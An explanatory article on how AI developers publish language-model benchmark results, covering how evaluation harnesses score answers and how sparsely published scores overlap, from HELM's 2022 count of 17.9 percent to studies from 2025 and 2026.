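# Why language models are reported on different benchmarks, and what this does to comparison

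## Benchmarks, scores and how developers publish them

A large language model is a program that takes in text and continues it. The same model can write code, answer exam questions and summarise a report, so no single measurement captures how good it is. Developers, the organisations that build and release models, rely on benchmarks. A benchmark is a fixed set of test items with a rule for scoring a model's answers. *Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) describes a public collection of results that covers 2,273 benchmarks.

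Developers mostly decide for themselves which benchmarks to run and which results to publish, so two well-known models may have few or no published results in common. *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (HELM), by Liang, Bommasani and colleagues (2022), lists 16 core scenarios, which are uses of a language model that differ in task, domain and language, each represented by a dataset. It reports that earlier work had tested the average model on only 17.9 percent of these scenarios, which raises the question of how far published scores can be used to compare models.

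### From a question to a score

MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding) is a benchmark of four-option questions in 57 subjects. One question is how the 2008 financial crisis affected America's international reputation. The correct answer, option A, is that the crisis damaged support for the American economic model. Option D is that it reduced worldwide use of the dollar. A 2023 Hugging Face blog post, *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?*, describes how three evaluation harnesses handle this question. A harness is the software that sends test questions to a model, reads its answers and computes the score.

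The harness first puts the question into a prompt, the text the model receives. The prompt might contain a line naming the subject, followed by the question, the lettered options and the word "Answer:". The model then returns a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) in its vocabulary. The programmers of the three harnesses chose different ways to turn these probabilities into an answer.

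Suppose the correct answer to a question is A, and the model gives the letter A a probability of 0.20, B 0.10, C and D 0.05 each, and the word "The" 0.30. MMLU's original code compares only the four letters, so it selects A and marks the model correct. HELM's harness uses the text the model would produce, which is "The", and marks the model wrong.

The harness from EleutherAI, a non-profit research lab, worked in yet another way in early 2023. It compared whole answers, letter and wording together. Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues give the general rule in *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models* (2024): compute the log probability of each candidate answer given the prompt, and take the highest. For an answer made of tokens t₁ to tₙ, that is

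log P(answer) = log P(t₁) + log P(t₂) + … + log P(tₙ),

where each probability takes the prompt and the preceding tokens as given. Every extra token adds another negative number, so long answers start at a disadvantage. In the financial-crisis item the right answer happens to be the longest of the four. A harness can divide the sum by the number of tokens to make up for this, or not.

Comparing probabilities suits models that have only had their first round of training and have not yet learned to answer questions in a set format. For finished models, the standard method is to let the model write an answer and check the text for an exact match, according to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025). Outsiders often have to use this method because developers of closed models do not always expose the probabilities. On GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 hard science questions,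 test harnesses commonly ask for a final letter in a fixed format and then, as the research organisation Epoch AI describes, search the reply for it with a text pattern. A model that gives the right answer in the wrong format can lose the point.

The harness repeats this process for every item and applies the metric. For multiple choice, the usual metric is accuracy, the number of right answers divided by the number of questions. A model that gets 150 of GPQA Diamond's 198 questions right scores 75.8 percent. A coding benchmark may instead run the model's program against a suite of tests, and some evaluators use a second language model as the grader. Lower scores are better on some benchmarks. Batzner and colleagues point out that 0.31 is a good score on a measure of toxic language but a poor one on a coding test.

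A published score depends on the model, the items, the prompt, the harness and the metric. Hugging Face tested Meta's LLaMA 65B on MMLU and got 0.637 with HELM's harness but 0.488 with EleutherAI's. The items used can also vary within a single benchmark. OpenAI ran only 477 of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, when it tested its o3 and o4-mini models, because of what Epoch AI calls infrastructure challenges.

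Evaluators also prepare models in different ways. In fine-tuning, the evaluator trains the model further on solved examples of the task, which changes the model's internal numbers and specialises it for that kind of question. In few-shot prompting, the evaluator leaves the model unchanged and puts a few solved examples in the prompt before the question. These examples mainly show what an answer should look like, so that the model is more likely to reply with an answer letter such as "A" than with a word such as "The". All three MMLU harnesses used five examples, which is written as "5-shot".

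A fine-tuned score measures what a model can do after training on a task, while a prompted score measures what it can do without that training. On HellaSwag, a benchmark in which the model picks the likeliest continuation of a short passage, Liang and colleagues found a fine-tuned score for Google's T5 and a prompted score for OpenAI's davinci. The difference was not cheating, since the T5 paper was written before few-shot prompting became popular.

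### Where the scores appear

Most readers first see a new model's scores in its release announcement, a blog post or press release from the developer. Baack, Buschek and Bohacek (2026), in *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders*, argue that announcements have largely replaced peer-reviewed papers as the place where developers establish what a model can do. The developer usually runs the tests, and it chooses which results to show. It may also include achievements that no benchmark covers. For example, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) mentions a formal, computer-checkable proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that took 30 hours.

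Outsiders cannot easily tell how many benchmark scores a developer may hold back, but one evaluation gives an indication. When METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, assessed the research abilities of Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic gave METR scores on 212 benchmarks. No announcement has room for that many, so developers have to select, and the number alone is not evidence of bad faith.

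A technical report is a longer paper on how the developer built and tested the model. The developer still does the testing but has space to describe the conditions. One example is the LLaMA paper, whose MMLU figures came from Meta's own adaptation of the original MMLU code.

Model cards and system cards are reference documents that accompany a release. A model card describes a model and its intended uses. System cards tend to be long and focus on safety, and they often combine the developer's tests with other people's. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) covers the company's own tests on health questions, false statements and attempts to get round the model's safeguards, with separate sections for evaluations by Apollo Research, a safety research organisation, and the UK's AI Security Institute. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 also includes an assessment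 by METR. METR drafted the summary, Anthropic could review and edit it, and METR approved the final wording. Most outside tests are published with less information about such arrangements.

Public leaderboards rank many models. The operator often runs the tests itself, as Hugging Face did for its Open LLM Leaderboard, using spare capacity on its computing cluster. Stanford CRFM's *Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU) on HELM* (2024) introduced a leaderboard with one standard set of prompts and published every raw prompt and prediction, partly because developers had been reporting MMLU scores using their own prompting methods. Other leaderboards only collect scores from elsewhere, so readers have to check which kind they are using.

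Results published by a model's own developer are called first-party results, and those published by anyone else are called third-party results. The distinction matters because a developer has a product to sell, but it can be hard to see within a single table. R&D World's *Benchmark Snapshot* (2026) notes that, for the comparison Anthropic published with Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, Anthropic ran its own model on its own harness and copied its rivals' figures from their published materials. Such a table combines separate experiments in which each company tested its own product, even though it looks like a single experiment.

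Developers and outside evaluators can describe the same model very differently, as they did when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* calls it "the world's most intelligent and aligned model" and reports 98 percent on FrontierMath Tier 4 (very hard mathematics), 99.9 percent on ARC-AGI-3 and 100 percent on ExploitBench. The same day, Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026) gave the model 61 on a general index that the company compiles from its own choice of tests, level with OpenAI's previous model and five points behind Claude Fable 5.1. Artificial Analysis discusses customer support, long documents and scientific programming, among other things, but none of the three benchmarks on which OpenAI reported near-perfect scores. Both sets of figures can be correct because they come from different tests. Third-party figures also have weaknesses,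 because outsiders usually reach a model through a commercial service, and Epoch AI names faults in those services as the biggest source of evaluation errors.

### The score matrix

A score matrix makes it easier to see which comparisons scattered results allow. It is a table with models as rows, benchmarks as columns and published scores in the cells. The example below is invented, with scores in percent. A dash means that nobody has published a result.

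| Model | Knowledge | Mathematics | Coding | Science | Office tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alder | 95 | 88 | 71 | – | – |
| Birch | 94 | – | – | 80 | 52 |
| Cedar | – | – | – | 84 | 60 |

Coverage is the share of a stated set of benchmarks on which a model has a published result. Alder and Birch each have results on three out of five, or 60 percent, and Cedar has 40 percent, for an average of 53 percent. Coverage depends on the set chosen, and a longer list of benchmarks would make the same three models look far less well tested. Real lists can be long. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) found 190 different benchmarks in 61 evaluation reports from major developers.

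Overlap is the number of benchmarks on which two models both have a result. Birch and Cedar overlap on two, and Cedar scores higher on both. Yet Birch's published scores average 75 and Cedar's 72, because Birch's average includes an easy test that Cedar's lacks. Alder and Cedar have no overlap, even though they cover 60 and 40 percent of the benchmarks.

Alder and Birch do share a column, Knowledge, where they score 95 and 94. This comparison may be of little use because the benchmark may be saturated, meaning that leading models all score so high that it no longer separates them. Akhtar and colleagues call a benchmark saturated when the top models' scores are both statistically indistinguishable and close to the highest level that models have reached on the test. They call it stagnation, which a new kind of model may end, when the top scores are close together but well below any ceiling.

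They measure the bunching with an index. Let s₁ be the best score and s₅ the fifth best, both as fractions, and let n be the number of test items. The estimated noise in the gap between the two scores is

SE = √( s₁(1 − s₁)/√n + s₅(1 − s₅)/√n ),

and the index is exp(−R²), where R = (s₁ − s₅)/SE. The ordinary formula for sampling error would divide by n. Akhtar and colleagues divide by √n so that a few enormous benchmarks do not dominate. On a test of 10,000 items with a best score of 95 percent and a fifth best of 94, the index comes to about 0.91. Put the fifth model at 80 percent and it drops to practically zero.

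Of the 60 benchmarks they examined, 29 had an index of 0.7 or more, which they count as high saturation. The exact count deserves some caution, because when they varied the formula's settings, fewer than half of the benchmarks stayed in the same one of five bands, though their order hardly changed. The index also measures only how close the models' scores are to each other, so five models all scoring about 30 percent would get a high value.

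Developers use "saturate" more loosely. OpenAI writes that GPT-6 Astra "saturates" FrontierMath Tier 4 and ARC-AGI-3, based only on that model's scores. Scores that high leave little room for improvement, but a benchmark on which one model scores 98 percent and the rest score far lower still separates the leader from the others.

Ranking Alder, Birch and Cedar requires answering three separate questions. One is which tests the developers reported, and coverage and overlap measure this.

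The evaluators may also have run the same test differently. If Birch's 80 in Science came from a prompt with five solved examples and Cedar's 84 from a prompt with none, the Science column contains two different measurements, and filling in the table's missing scores would not fix that.

The dashes in the table can have different causes. Cedar may have no Coding score because the benchmark came out after Cedar did, in which case the dash is no evidence of how well Cedar writes code. Or Cedar's developer may have run the test, got 55, seen Alder's 71 and left the result out. That would be selective reporting, which means publishing some results and withholding others because of what they show. Statisticians call such scores missing not at random, since their absence depends on what the scores are or would have been. Readers would have reason to mark Cedar down for coding only in the second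 case, but they can't tell from the table which case applies because both appear as a dash.

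## The 2022 finding that models had been tested on 17.9 percent of HELM's core scenarios

The invented table of Alder, Birch and Cedar has a real counterpart. In 2022 Liang and colleagues at Stanford University tested 30 language models on the same scenarios in the same way. To show how patchy the record had been, they also searched earlier publications for each model's results on those scenarios. They found that models had been tested, on average, on 17.9 percent of the core scenarios.

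### How the team counted

Liang and colleagues first surveyed more than 40 models, including some they could not access and never tested, such as Google's PaLM and DeepMind's Gopher. They listed every dataset used in the papers that introduced the models and in three large collections of tests (SuperGLUE, EleutherAI's harness and BIG-Bench), and found 405 different datasets. They refer to 33 earlier evaluations, although one of the 33 entries in their summary is HELM itself.

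The lists vary widely in length. The PaLM paper used 262 datasets, the GPT-3 paper 37, the T5 paper 18 and the write-up of EleutherAI's GPT-J only five. The count for Cohere, a company that sells access to its models, is zero. Excluding HELM, the median entry has 14 datasets, or about 3.5 percent of the 405.

The 17.9 percent comes from a smaller table that covers only HELM's 16 core scenarios.

| Task | Core scenarios |
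|---|---|
| Question answering | NaturalQuestions (with a supporting text), NaturalQuestions (without one), BoolQ, NarrativeQA, QuAC, HellaSwag, OpenBookQA, TruthfulQA, MMLU |
| Ranking search results | MS MARCO (regular), MS MARCO (TREC) |
| Summarising news | CNN/DailyMail, XSUM |
| Judging the sentiment of reviews | IMDB |
| Detecting toxic comments | CivilComments |
| Other text classification | RAFT |

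Each scenario has a row and each model a column, with a tick wherever Liang and colleagues found a published result. Their abstract mentions 30 models, which would make 30 × 16 = 480 cells and about 86 ticks. The table itself has only 28 columns. It leaves out two OpenAI models for writing code, which the team tested on reasoning instead. That makes 28 × 16 = 448 cells, and 80 of them contain a tick:

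80 / 448 = 0.179, or 17.9 percent.

Before HELM, the average model had results on 2.9 of the core scenarios, and the average scenario had results for five models. HELM's own runs later covered 96.0 percent of the model-scenario pairs.

The existing results were concentrated in some of the 16 scenarios. BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, and HellaSwag, the passage-continuation benchmark, each had results for many models. Several other scenarios had none, so nobody could use them to compare models.

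This clustering matters because coverage does not determine overlap. Suppose 16 models all had results on the same five scenarios and the other 12 models had none. That also makes 80 results and 17.9 percent, and a reader could compare any of the 16 models with any other on five tests. Now suppose instead that every model had three results, scattered at random over the 16 scenarios. Coverage would be nearly the same, at 18.8 percent. But the chance that all three of one model's scenarios fall among the 13 that another model lacks is

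(13 × 12 × 11) / (16 × 15 × 14) = 0.51,

so about half of all pairs would have nothing in common. The real record fell somewhere between these extremes.

### What counted as a result

Liang and colleagues counted generously, accepting results from any later paper as well as from the one that introduced the model. T5 got its tick for HellaSwag from a 2022 paper on another Google model, UL2. The paper also reported T5's results on several other datasets. They accepted any test conditions too, so a tick might stand for a fine-tuned score, a 5-shot score or a score from a prompt with no examples.

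Both rules raise the figure. Coverage would have been lower if the count had included only results that developers had published about their own models, and lower still if it had included only results obtained in the same way. The team put a fuller version of the table online, which covers all 42 HELM scenarios, gives the scores, and uses colour to mark which earlier tests were comparable with HELM's. The 17.9 percent counts any published result, comparable or not, so the share of scores that a reader could safely compare was smaller.

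The 17.9 percent figure would also be lower if it counted each metric separately. HELM measures up to seven things on each scenario, including accuracy, robustness to typing errors and toxicity, and uses 98 combinations of scenario and metric. Most earlier benchmarks concentrated on accuracy. If all 80 earlier results were for accuracy alone, they would fill 80 of 2,744 cells (98 combinations × 28 models), or 2.9 percent.

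The team may have overlooked some papers, which would make the figure too low. Each missed result would add about 0.2 of a percentage point, so coverage would reach 25 percent only if the team had missed 32 results, more than a quarter of all published results.

The figure cannot show how selective developers were, because its blanks are as ambiguous as the dashes in the invented table.

### T5, Anthropic-LM and the models with no results

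Liang and colleagues give the example of T5, which Google published in 2019, and Anthropic-LM, an early Anthropic model. The papers that introduced them had no dataset in common.

HELM's survey lists 18 test datasets for T5 and nine for Anthropic's model. (The nine come from a 2022 Anthropic paper, whereas the comparison with T5 cites one from 2021, so the lists may not match exactly.) But the original papers gave no shared score on which to compare the models. Later work could supply one, as the UL2 paper did for T5 and other models on HellaSwag, but outsiders, including the HELM team, had to ask Anthropic for permission to run its model.

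Much of the gap is innocent, because research habits changed in the two years between the papers. T5 came out before OpenAI's GPT-3 made few-shot prompting popular in 2020, and Anthropic trained its model further on human feedback. In a footnote on HellaSwag, Liang and colleagues write that they do not mean to accuse any individual paper of evaluating improperly. They are concerned with the papers' combined effect, since every team can choose sensible tests for its own purposes and still leave readers with nothing to compare.

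Liang and colleagues write that some models had no results at all, and name J1-Grande from AI21 Labs, Cohere's xlarge model and YaLM from the Russian company Yandex. *Language Models are Changing AI*, the announcement of HELM by Bommasani, Liang and Lee (2022), says slightly more carefully that such models "essentially do not report public results". The qualification is sensible, because HELM's own survey lists one dataset for YaLM.

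J1-Grande shows how a column can be blank without anybody hiding results. AI21 Labs' paper on its J1 models covered 12 datasets, but the company trained and released J1-Grande later. AI21 Labs was selling access to J1-Grande, and Cohere to its xlarge model, but a customer choosing between them would have found no published score for either.

### Objections to the list of scenarios

HELM's designers drew up the list of scenarios themselves. They started from the research topics of a large 2022 conference on language processing and listed the standard tasks for each topic. They dropped tasks that do not suit a model limited to English text, such as translation and image captioning. They then kept only the tasks they judged users would meet directly, which ruled out natural language inference (deciding whether one sentence follows from another) and the grammatical analysis of sentences. They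 chose datasets for each remaining task. Their stated principles, which did not include popularity with developers, were to cover the range of uses, keep the set small and favour tasks that matter to users.

That is a reasonable way to design a new benchmark, but it is a strict test of old papers. A developer that had tested its model thoroughly on translation and inference got no credit for that. The GPT-3 paper's 37 datasets were a long list for the time, but at most 16 scenarios could count.

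The two MS MARCO scenarios are the easiest to object to. They require the model to rank passages of text by how well each answers a search query. HELM asks the model about each passage separately, so a single query takes many calls. Liang and colleagues call this use of language models unorthodox, include it as a proof of concept, and mention only one recent attempt to do something similar by prompting. Few developers would have thought to report such a test, yet the two scenarios make up an eighth of the table.

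Other scenarios were too new for some of the models. RAFT and TruthfulQA date from 2021, so neither the 2019 T5 paper nor the 2020 GPT-3 paper could have included them. The developers did not cause these gaps, though later researchers could have filled them.

The scenarios also differ in size. *Efficient Benchmarking of Language Models* (2023) points out that HELM's scenario groupings can have historical reasons, such as how earlier researchers bundled their datasets. RAFT draws on 11 datasets and MMLU has 57 subjects, but each counts as one scenario. NaturalQuestions counts as two because HELM runs it both with and without a supporting text. Splitting or merging scenarios would change the percentage even if no one ran another test.

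The columns have a similar problem. The 28 models belong to 15 families, and the members of a family differ mainly in size. GPT-3 and Cohere's model each take up four columns, so one company's decision about what to publish can count four times in the average. The columns also exclude every model the team could not access. PaLM is missing, for example, although its developer had tested it on more datasets than any other model in the survey. If PaLM had results on all 16 scenarios, adding it would raise coverage to 20.7 percent.

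A rough calculation shows how far some of these objections could move the figure.

| What the count leaves out | Results / cells | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 80 / 448 | 17.9% |
| J1-Grande, Cohere xlarge and YaLM | 80 / 400 | 20.0% |
| The two MS MARCO scenarios | 80 / 392 | 20.4% |
| Those three models and both MS MARCO scenarios | 80 / 350 | 22.9% |
| All of the above and Cohere's three other models | 80 / 308 | 26.0% |

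These percentages are upper limits, because the calculation treats the removed rows and columns as blank. Any ticks in them would have to be subtracted from the 80. Even in the most lenient version, about three quarters of the table is empty.

A different list could give a very different figure. A list of the datasets that developers used most would, by construction, produce much higher coverage, while longer lists tend to lower it. HELM has 42 scenarios in all, and 21 of them had not been used in any of the earlier work surveyed. Coverage of the full set could therefore hardly have exceeded 50 percent, which makes the 16 core scenarios the more favorable choice. The decimal in 17.9 suggests more precision than a measure of coverage can support. "Roughly a fifth, on one defensible list of everyday language tasks" would be a fair summary.

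The figure also dates from November 2022. Bommasani and colleagues noted that Meta had released its model Galactica the day before they published, and that AI21 Labs and Cohere had both released models within the previous week that HELM had not yet tested. Most of the developers in the table have since replaced their models, and researchers have written many new benchmarks. HELM entered maintenance mode on 1 June 2026, according to its software documentation, Stanford CRFM's *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models (HELM)*.

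## How much developers' published results overlap now

Researchers have made several counts since HELM's, each covering different models, benchmarks and kinds of publication. In nearly all of them, most of the possible scores are missing, and those that exist cluster on a few popular tests.

### Launch announcements in 2025

Baack and colleagues recorded every benchmark mentioned in the announcements of 139 models that 11 developers released in 2025. They chose the developers by their models' standing on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two models' answers, and by a Stanford list of notable models. Four developers are Chinese and seven are American or European. The announcements for 27 of the models mentioned no benchmarks. Those for the other 112 mentioned 231 different benchmarks in total.

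Of these benchmarks, 146 (63.2 percent) appeared in only one developer's releases, and 89 (38.5 percent) appeared in only one release. The most common benchmark, AIME 2025, a set of 30 problems from an American mathematics competition for school students, appeared in 46.8 percent of the releases analysed. The tenth most common, MMMLU, a translation of MMLU into other languages, appeared in 24.5 percent, and the fifteenth, HMMT 2025, another mathematics competition, appeared in 16.0 percent.

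If 46.8 percent of releases include AIME 2025, the chance that two releases picked at random both include it is about 0.468 × 0.468, or 22 percent. The chance is 6 percent for MMMLU and below 3 percent for HMMT 2025. Two releases may still share some other benchmark, but a reader usually can't compare them on a particular one.

Developers often release one model in several sizes, and some release many more sizes than others. Baack and colleagues recorded every size but merged the sizes of each model before counting, so a benchmark reported for five sizes of one model counts once. (HELM's table had a column for each size.) They counted versions such as "Pro" and "Flash" as separate releases if the developer made separate performance claims for them. The shares in the paper fit a total of 94 releases but not 112 or 139, so 94 is probably the number left after merging.

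A simple count of mentions would favour the pet benchmarks of developers that release many models. To rank benchmarks by popularity, Baack and colleagues therefore used the geometric mean of two numbers:

popularity = √(number of developers × number of releases).

A benchmark that one developer mentions in 30 releases would have a popularity of √(1 × 30) = 5.5. One that eight developers mention in a total of 12 releases would rank higher, at √(8 × 12) = 9.8. AIME 2025 comes first on this measure too, followed by GPQA Diamond and LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems.

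Baack and colleagues left out model cards and research papers because they wanted to study how developers advertise models to the public. Their count therefore understates how much published results overlap, because two developers may both report a test in their technical reports but not in their announcements. The exclusion matters most for safety. For example, none of the 231 benchmarks tests how a model portrays race and gender or whether it resists malicious instructions hidden in a document. Developers usually put such results in model cards.

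The 63.2 percent is also easy to misread because it is a share of benchmarks, not of results, so a test that one developer mentioned once counts as much as AIME 2025. The paper's other figures allow a rough estimate of the share of results, if 94 is the right number of releases. The 182 benchmarks that appeared in five releases or fewer account for about 386 mentions. The remaining 49, about a fifth of the list, account for between 530 and 1,036 mentions, or 58 to 73 percent of the total. Most of the results that developers announce therefore come from tests that appear in at least six releases. Even so, a table of all 94 releases and 231 benchmarks would have results in only 4.2 to 6.5 percent of its cells.

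### The score matrix of 2026

A wider search finds many more scores but also more benchmarks. For *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026) started with a few recent models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, and collected scores from each model's announcement, system card, technical report and Hugging Face page. These documents usually include some rivals' scores too. They added each rival to their list and searched its documents in the same way, until no new models appeared. They then took more scores from six leaderboards.

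By May 2026, a table of 188 models and 316 benchmarks had scores in only 4,493 of its 59,408 cells, or 7.6 percent. Short lists of results are only part of the cause, since even the 43 rows of benchmark results that Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer, reported for its model Kimi K2.5 would cover less than 14 percent of the 316 benchmarks.

Zeng and Papailiopoulos needed a fuller table to estimate the missing scores from the existing ones, so they removed sparse rows and columns. The invented table of Alder, Birch and Cedar shows how this works. It has scores in 8 of its 15 cells, or 53 percent. Requiring at least two scores in every row and column removes Mathematics and Coding, which have one each, and raises the fill to 6 of 9 cells, or 67 percent. Alder then has only its Knowledge score, so it is removed too. That leaves Knowledge with only Birch's score, so Knowledge is also removed. The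 remaining table has Birch's and Cedar's scores on Science and Office tasks, and is 100 percent full even though nobody has run a new test.

The real filter works the same way. Zeng and Papailiopoulos first merged near-duplicate models and benchmarks, which left the fill at 7.6 percent. They then kept only models with at least 15 scores and benchmarks with at least eight, and repeated the check until no more models or benchmarks dropped out. The table shows the results for this filter and for some stricter settings they tried.

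| Minimum scores per model / per benchmark | Models | Benchmarks | Scores | Cells with a score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No minimum | 188 | 316 | 4,493 | 7.6% |
| 15 / 8 | 84 | 133 | 2,604 | 23.3% |
| 15 / 12 | 61 | 81 | 1,811 | 36.7% |
| 20 / 12 | 41 | 69 | 1,353 | 47.8% |
| 20 / 16 | 0 | 0 | 0 | – |

The 23.3 percent figure therefore describes the better-documented part of the record, left after discarding more than half of the models and benchmarks and 42 percent of the scores. In the last row, which requires at least 20 scores per model and 16 per benchmark, removing the models and benchmarks that fall short pushes others below the minimum until none remain.

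The matrix behind these figures includes leaderboard scores as well as developers' own results. The paper gives conflicting figures for how many scores come from the model's developer. One passage attributes about half of the scores to other sources, while another attributes roughly four in five to the developer. Depending on which is right, developers' results about their own models fill between 12 and 19 percent of the filtered table.

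Zeng and Papailiopoulos updated the matrix in August 2026. The number of scores had nearly doubled to 8,713, but the matrix now had 283 models and 712 benchmarks, so the share of cells with a score fell to 4.3 percent. The same filter as before left 129 models and 253 benchmarks, with scores in 15.0 percent of the cells.

### Languages other than English

Overlap is even smaller on multilingual tests. *The State and Fate of Multilingual, Contextual Evaluation in the NLP World* (Uppadhyay, Beniwal and colleagues, 2026) audited 23 models released between 2024 and 2026. The audit covered technical reports, model cards and blog posts, so it could count results that a developer had left out of its announcement. It found no multilingual tests for 35 percent of the models, and 93 percent of the cells in its table of models and multilingual datasets were empty.

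The three most common datasets were INCLUDE (exam-style knowledge questions), FLORES-200 (translation) and MGSM (school mathematics). Each appeared in the reports on only four models. Four models form six pairs, so at most 18 of the 253 pairs among 23 models, or 7 percent, can be compared on at least one of these datasets.

Uppadhyay and colleagues also surveyed 51 multilingual benchmarks covering 219 languages, so a lack of tests does not explain the shortage of multilingual evidence. Developers hardly use the benchmarks that native speakers wrote from scratch, such as IrokoBench for African languages and MILU for Indian ones. Even Kimi K2.5, with its 43 rows of results, is among the models for which the audit found little multilingual evidence, and its developers describe it as "very English centric".

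The audit seems to conflict with the count of announcements on one point. MMMLU appeared in about a quarter of the releases that Baack and colleagues analysed but is not among the three most common datasets in the audit, most likely because the two teams chose different models. With only 23 models, replacing a few could change the order, so the sparseness is more certain than the ranking.

Agarwal and Jain (2026), in *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models*, found that Indian developers building models for the same group of languages report different tests. Sarvam AI reports a test called IndiVibe for its largest model, Krutrim AI reports BharatBench, and the university-led consortium BharatGen reports six other tests for Param2. None of these appears on another developer's list. Another test, MILU, has been reported for both Sarvam's smaller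 model and BharatGen's PARAM-1, but BharatGen did not report it for Param2, the successor to PARAM-1.

Many Indian developers do not appear in such comparisons. The Indian government supports 12 organisations in building models, and Agarwal and Jain found no public results for ten of them in any of the eight areas they studied. Some of the ten may not have finished a model yet, so the missing results do not show that they are hiding poor scores.

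### Safety and other responsible-AI tests

*Responsible AI* (2026), a chapter of the yearly AI Index from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), shows which of 18 benchmarks the developers of seven well-known models reported. Nine measure capability and nine measure "responsible AI", a term that covers safety, fairness, factual accuracy and similar qualities.

| Model | Capability (out of 9) | Responsible AI (out of 9) |
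|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 8 | 1 |
| Gemini 3 | 8 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 8 | 3 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 6 | 0 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 3 | 0 |
| Mistral 3 Large | 3 | 1 |
| Grok 4.1 | 0 | 0 |
| All seven | 36 of 63 (57%) | 5 of 63 (8%) |

The leading models' published results overlap heavily on capability benchmarks. GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 and Claude Opus 4.5 each lack a result on only one, so all three share at least six. There is almost no overlap on responsible AI benchmarks. GPT-5.2 has a result only on StrongREJECT, which tests whether a model refuses harmful requests, and no other developer in the table reported it. Only Claude Opus 4.5 and Mistral 3 Large could share a responsible AI benchmark, and at most one, so at least 20 of the 21 possible pairs of models share none.

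Stanford HAI slightly overstates the overlap when it writes that almost all developers of leading models report capability benchmarks such as MMLU, GPQA, AIME and SWE-bench Verified. Its table of reported benchmarks has no ticks for Grok 4.1 and only three each for Llama 4 Maverick and Mistral 3 Large, so none of these models can have all four. The table also makes results look more comparable than they are. Results on MMLU, the harder MMLU-Pro and the translated MMMLU all count towards the same row, so two models can both get a tick without having taken the same test.

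A model with an empty column can still have published scores. Grok 4.1 passed Zeng and Papailiopoulos's filter, so they found at least 15 scores for it. They accepted results from leaderboards and other companies, and they looked for far more than 18 benchmarks.

Stanford HAI points out that developers run their own safety evaluations and let teams attack their models before release, but rarely publish results on a common set of tests. The 8 percent therefore doesn't show that developers neglect safety. But without common tests, a reader can learn a good deal from each company's system card and still be unable to tell whose model is safer.

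### Why the percentages do not form a trend

These figures and HELM's 17.9 percent are percentages of different things, so comparing them doesn't show whether reporting has become better or worse.

| Count | Models | Benchmarks | Whose results count | Cells with a result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HELM, 2022 | 28 | 16, chosen by the HELM team | Anyone's | 17.9% |
| Baack and colleagues | About 94 releases | 231, all that the announcements mention | The developer's, in its announcement | 4.2–6.5% (estimate) |
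| Zeng and Papailiopoulos, May 2026 | 188 | 316, all that the search found | Developers' and leaderboards' | 7.6% |
| The same, filtered | 84 | 133 with at least eight scores | Developers' and leaderboards' | 23.3% |
| Uppadhyay and colleagues | 23 | Multilingual datasets only | The developer's, in any document | 7% |
| Stanford HAI, capability | 7 | 9, all well known | The developer's | 57% |
| Stanford HAI, responsible AI | 7 | 9, chosen by topic | The developer's | 8% |

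Coverage depends most on the list of benchmarks. HELM's team drew up its own list, whereas Baack and colleagues and Zeng and Papailiopoulos included benchmarks because somebody had reported results on them. In their collections, coverage falls if a developer creates a new benchmark and publishes one score on it, even though readers can still make every comparison they could before.

The percentage of the table that is filled depends on how many benchmarks it includes. For the announcements of 2025, a table with all 231 benchmarks is 4.2 to 6.5 percent full, well below 17.9 percent. With only the 15 most common benchmarks, a table of the same announcements would be between 23 and 37 percent full, well above 17.9 percent.

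Even the two versions of the 2026 matrix, which the same researchers compiled using the same filter, do not show a decline in reporting. The number of benchmarks in the unfiltered table more than doubled between May and August, and part of that growth may come from a more thorough search.

Repeating HELM's count with its 16 scenarios and today's models would not help much, because a low figure would partly reflect developers dropping tests that had become too easy, which is a different problem from patchy reporting. MMLU is one of the 16, and Agarwal and Jain found no reported MMLU score for any of four leading models of August 2026, including GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5. Measuring a trend properly would require the same rules for choosing models and benchmarks every year.

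### How large the common core is

Zeng and Papailiopoulos provide more direct evidence of how much models' published results overlap, because they looked for the largest blocks of their filtered matrix with no missing entries.

| Benchmarks in the block | Models with a score on all of them |
|---|---|
| 4 | 42 |
| 7 | 11 |
| 10 | 7 |
| 13 | 6 |

Of the 84 better-documented models, 42 can be compared on the same four benchmarks, and 11 on the same seven. These counts use leaderboard scores as well as developers' own results, and would probably be lower with developers' results alone.

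The 2025 announcements point to a core of similar size. About 17 of the 231 benchmarks appeared in announcements from six or more of the 11 developers, though these developers did not necessarily use them for every model. The most popular include AIME 2025, GPQA Diamond, LiveCodeBench, MMLU-Pro and SWE-bench Verified. Nearly all of the top 15 test mathematics, coding, or academic knowledge and reasoning.

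The most commonly reported benchmarks also differ between groups of developers. GPQA Diamond is the most popular benchmark among Western developers but only the eighth most popular among Chinese developers. MMMU, which asks university-level questions about images, ranks second among Western developers and thirtieth among Chinese ones. LiveCodeBench ranks first for models that anyone can download but fourteenth for closed models. Two closed American models will therefore tend to have more published results in common than an American model and a Chinese one.

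Even fewer benchmarks are shared when models from smaller developers are included. Agarwal and Jain looked up the best published score on 30 benchmarks, not counting Indian-language tests, for each of three groups: the four leading models, three mid-sized models from outside India, and four Indian models. In one place they say that only GPQA Diamond has results from all three groups, and in another that only BrowseComp does, but their tables show three such benchmarks.

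| Benchmark | Best leading model | Best mid-sized model | Best Indian model |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 94.1 | 87.2 | 78.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam, with tools (expert questions in many subjects) | 64.7 | 46.0 | 11.2 |
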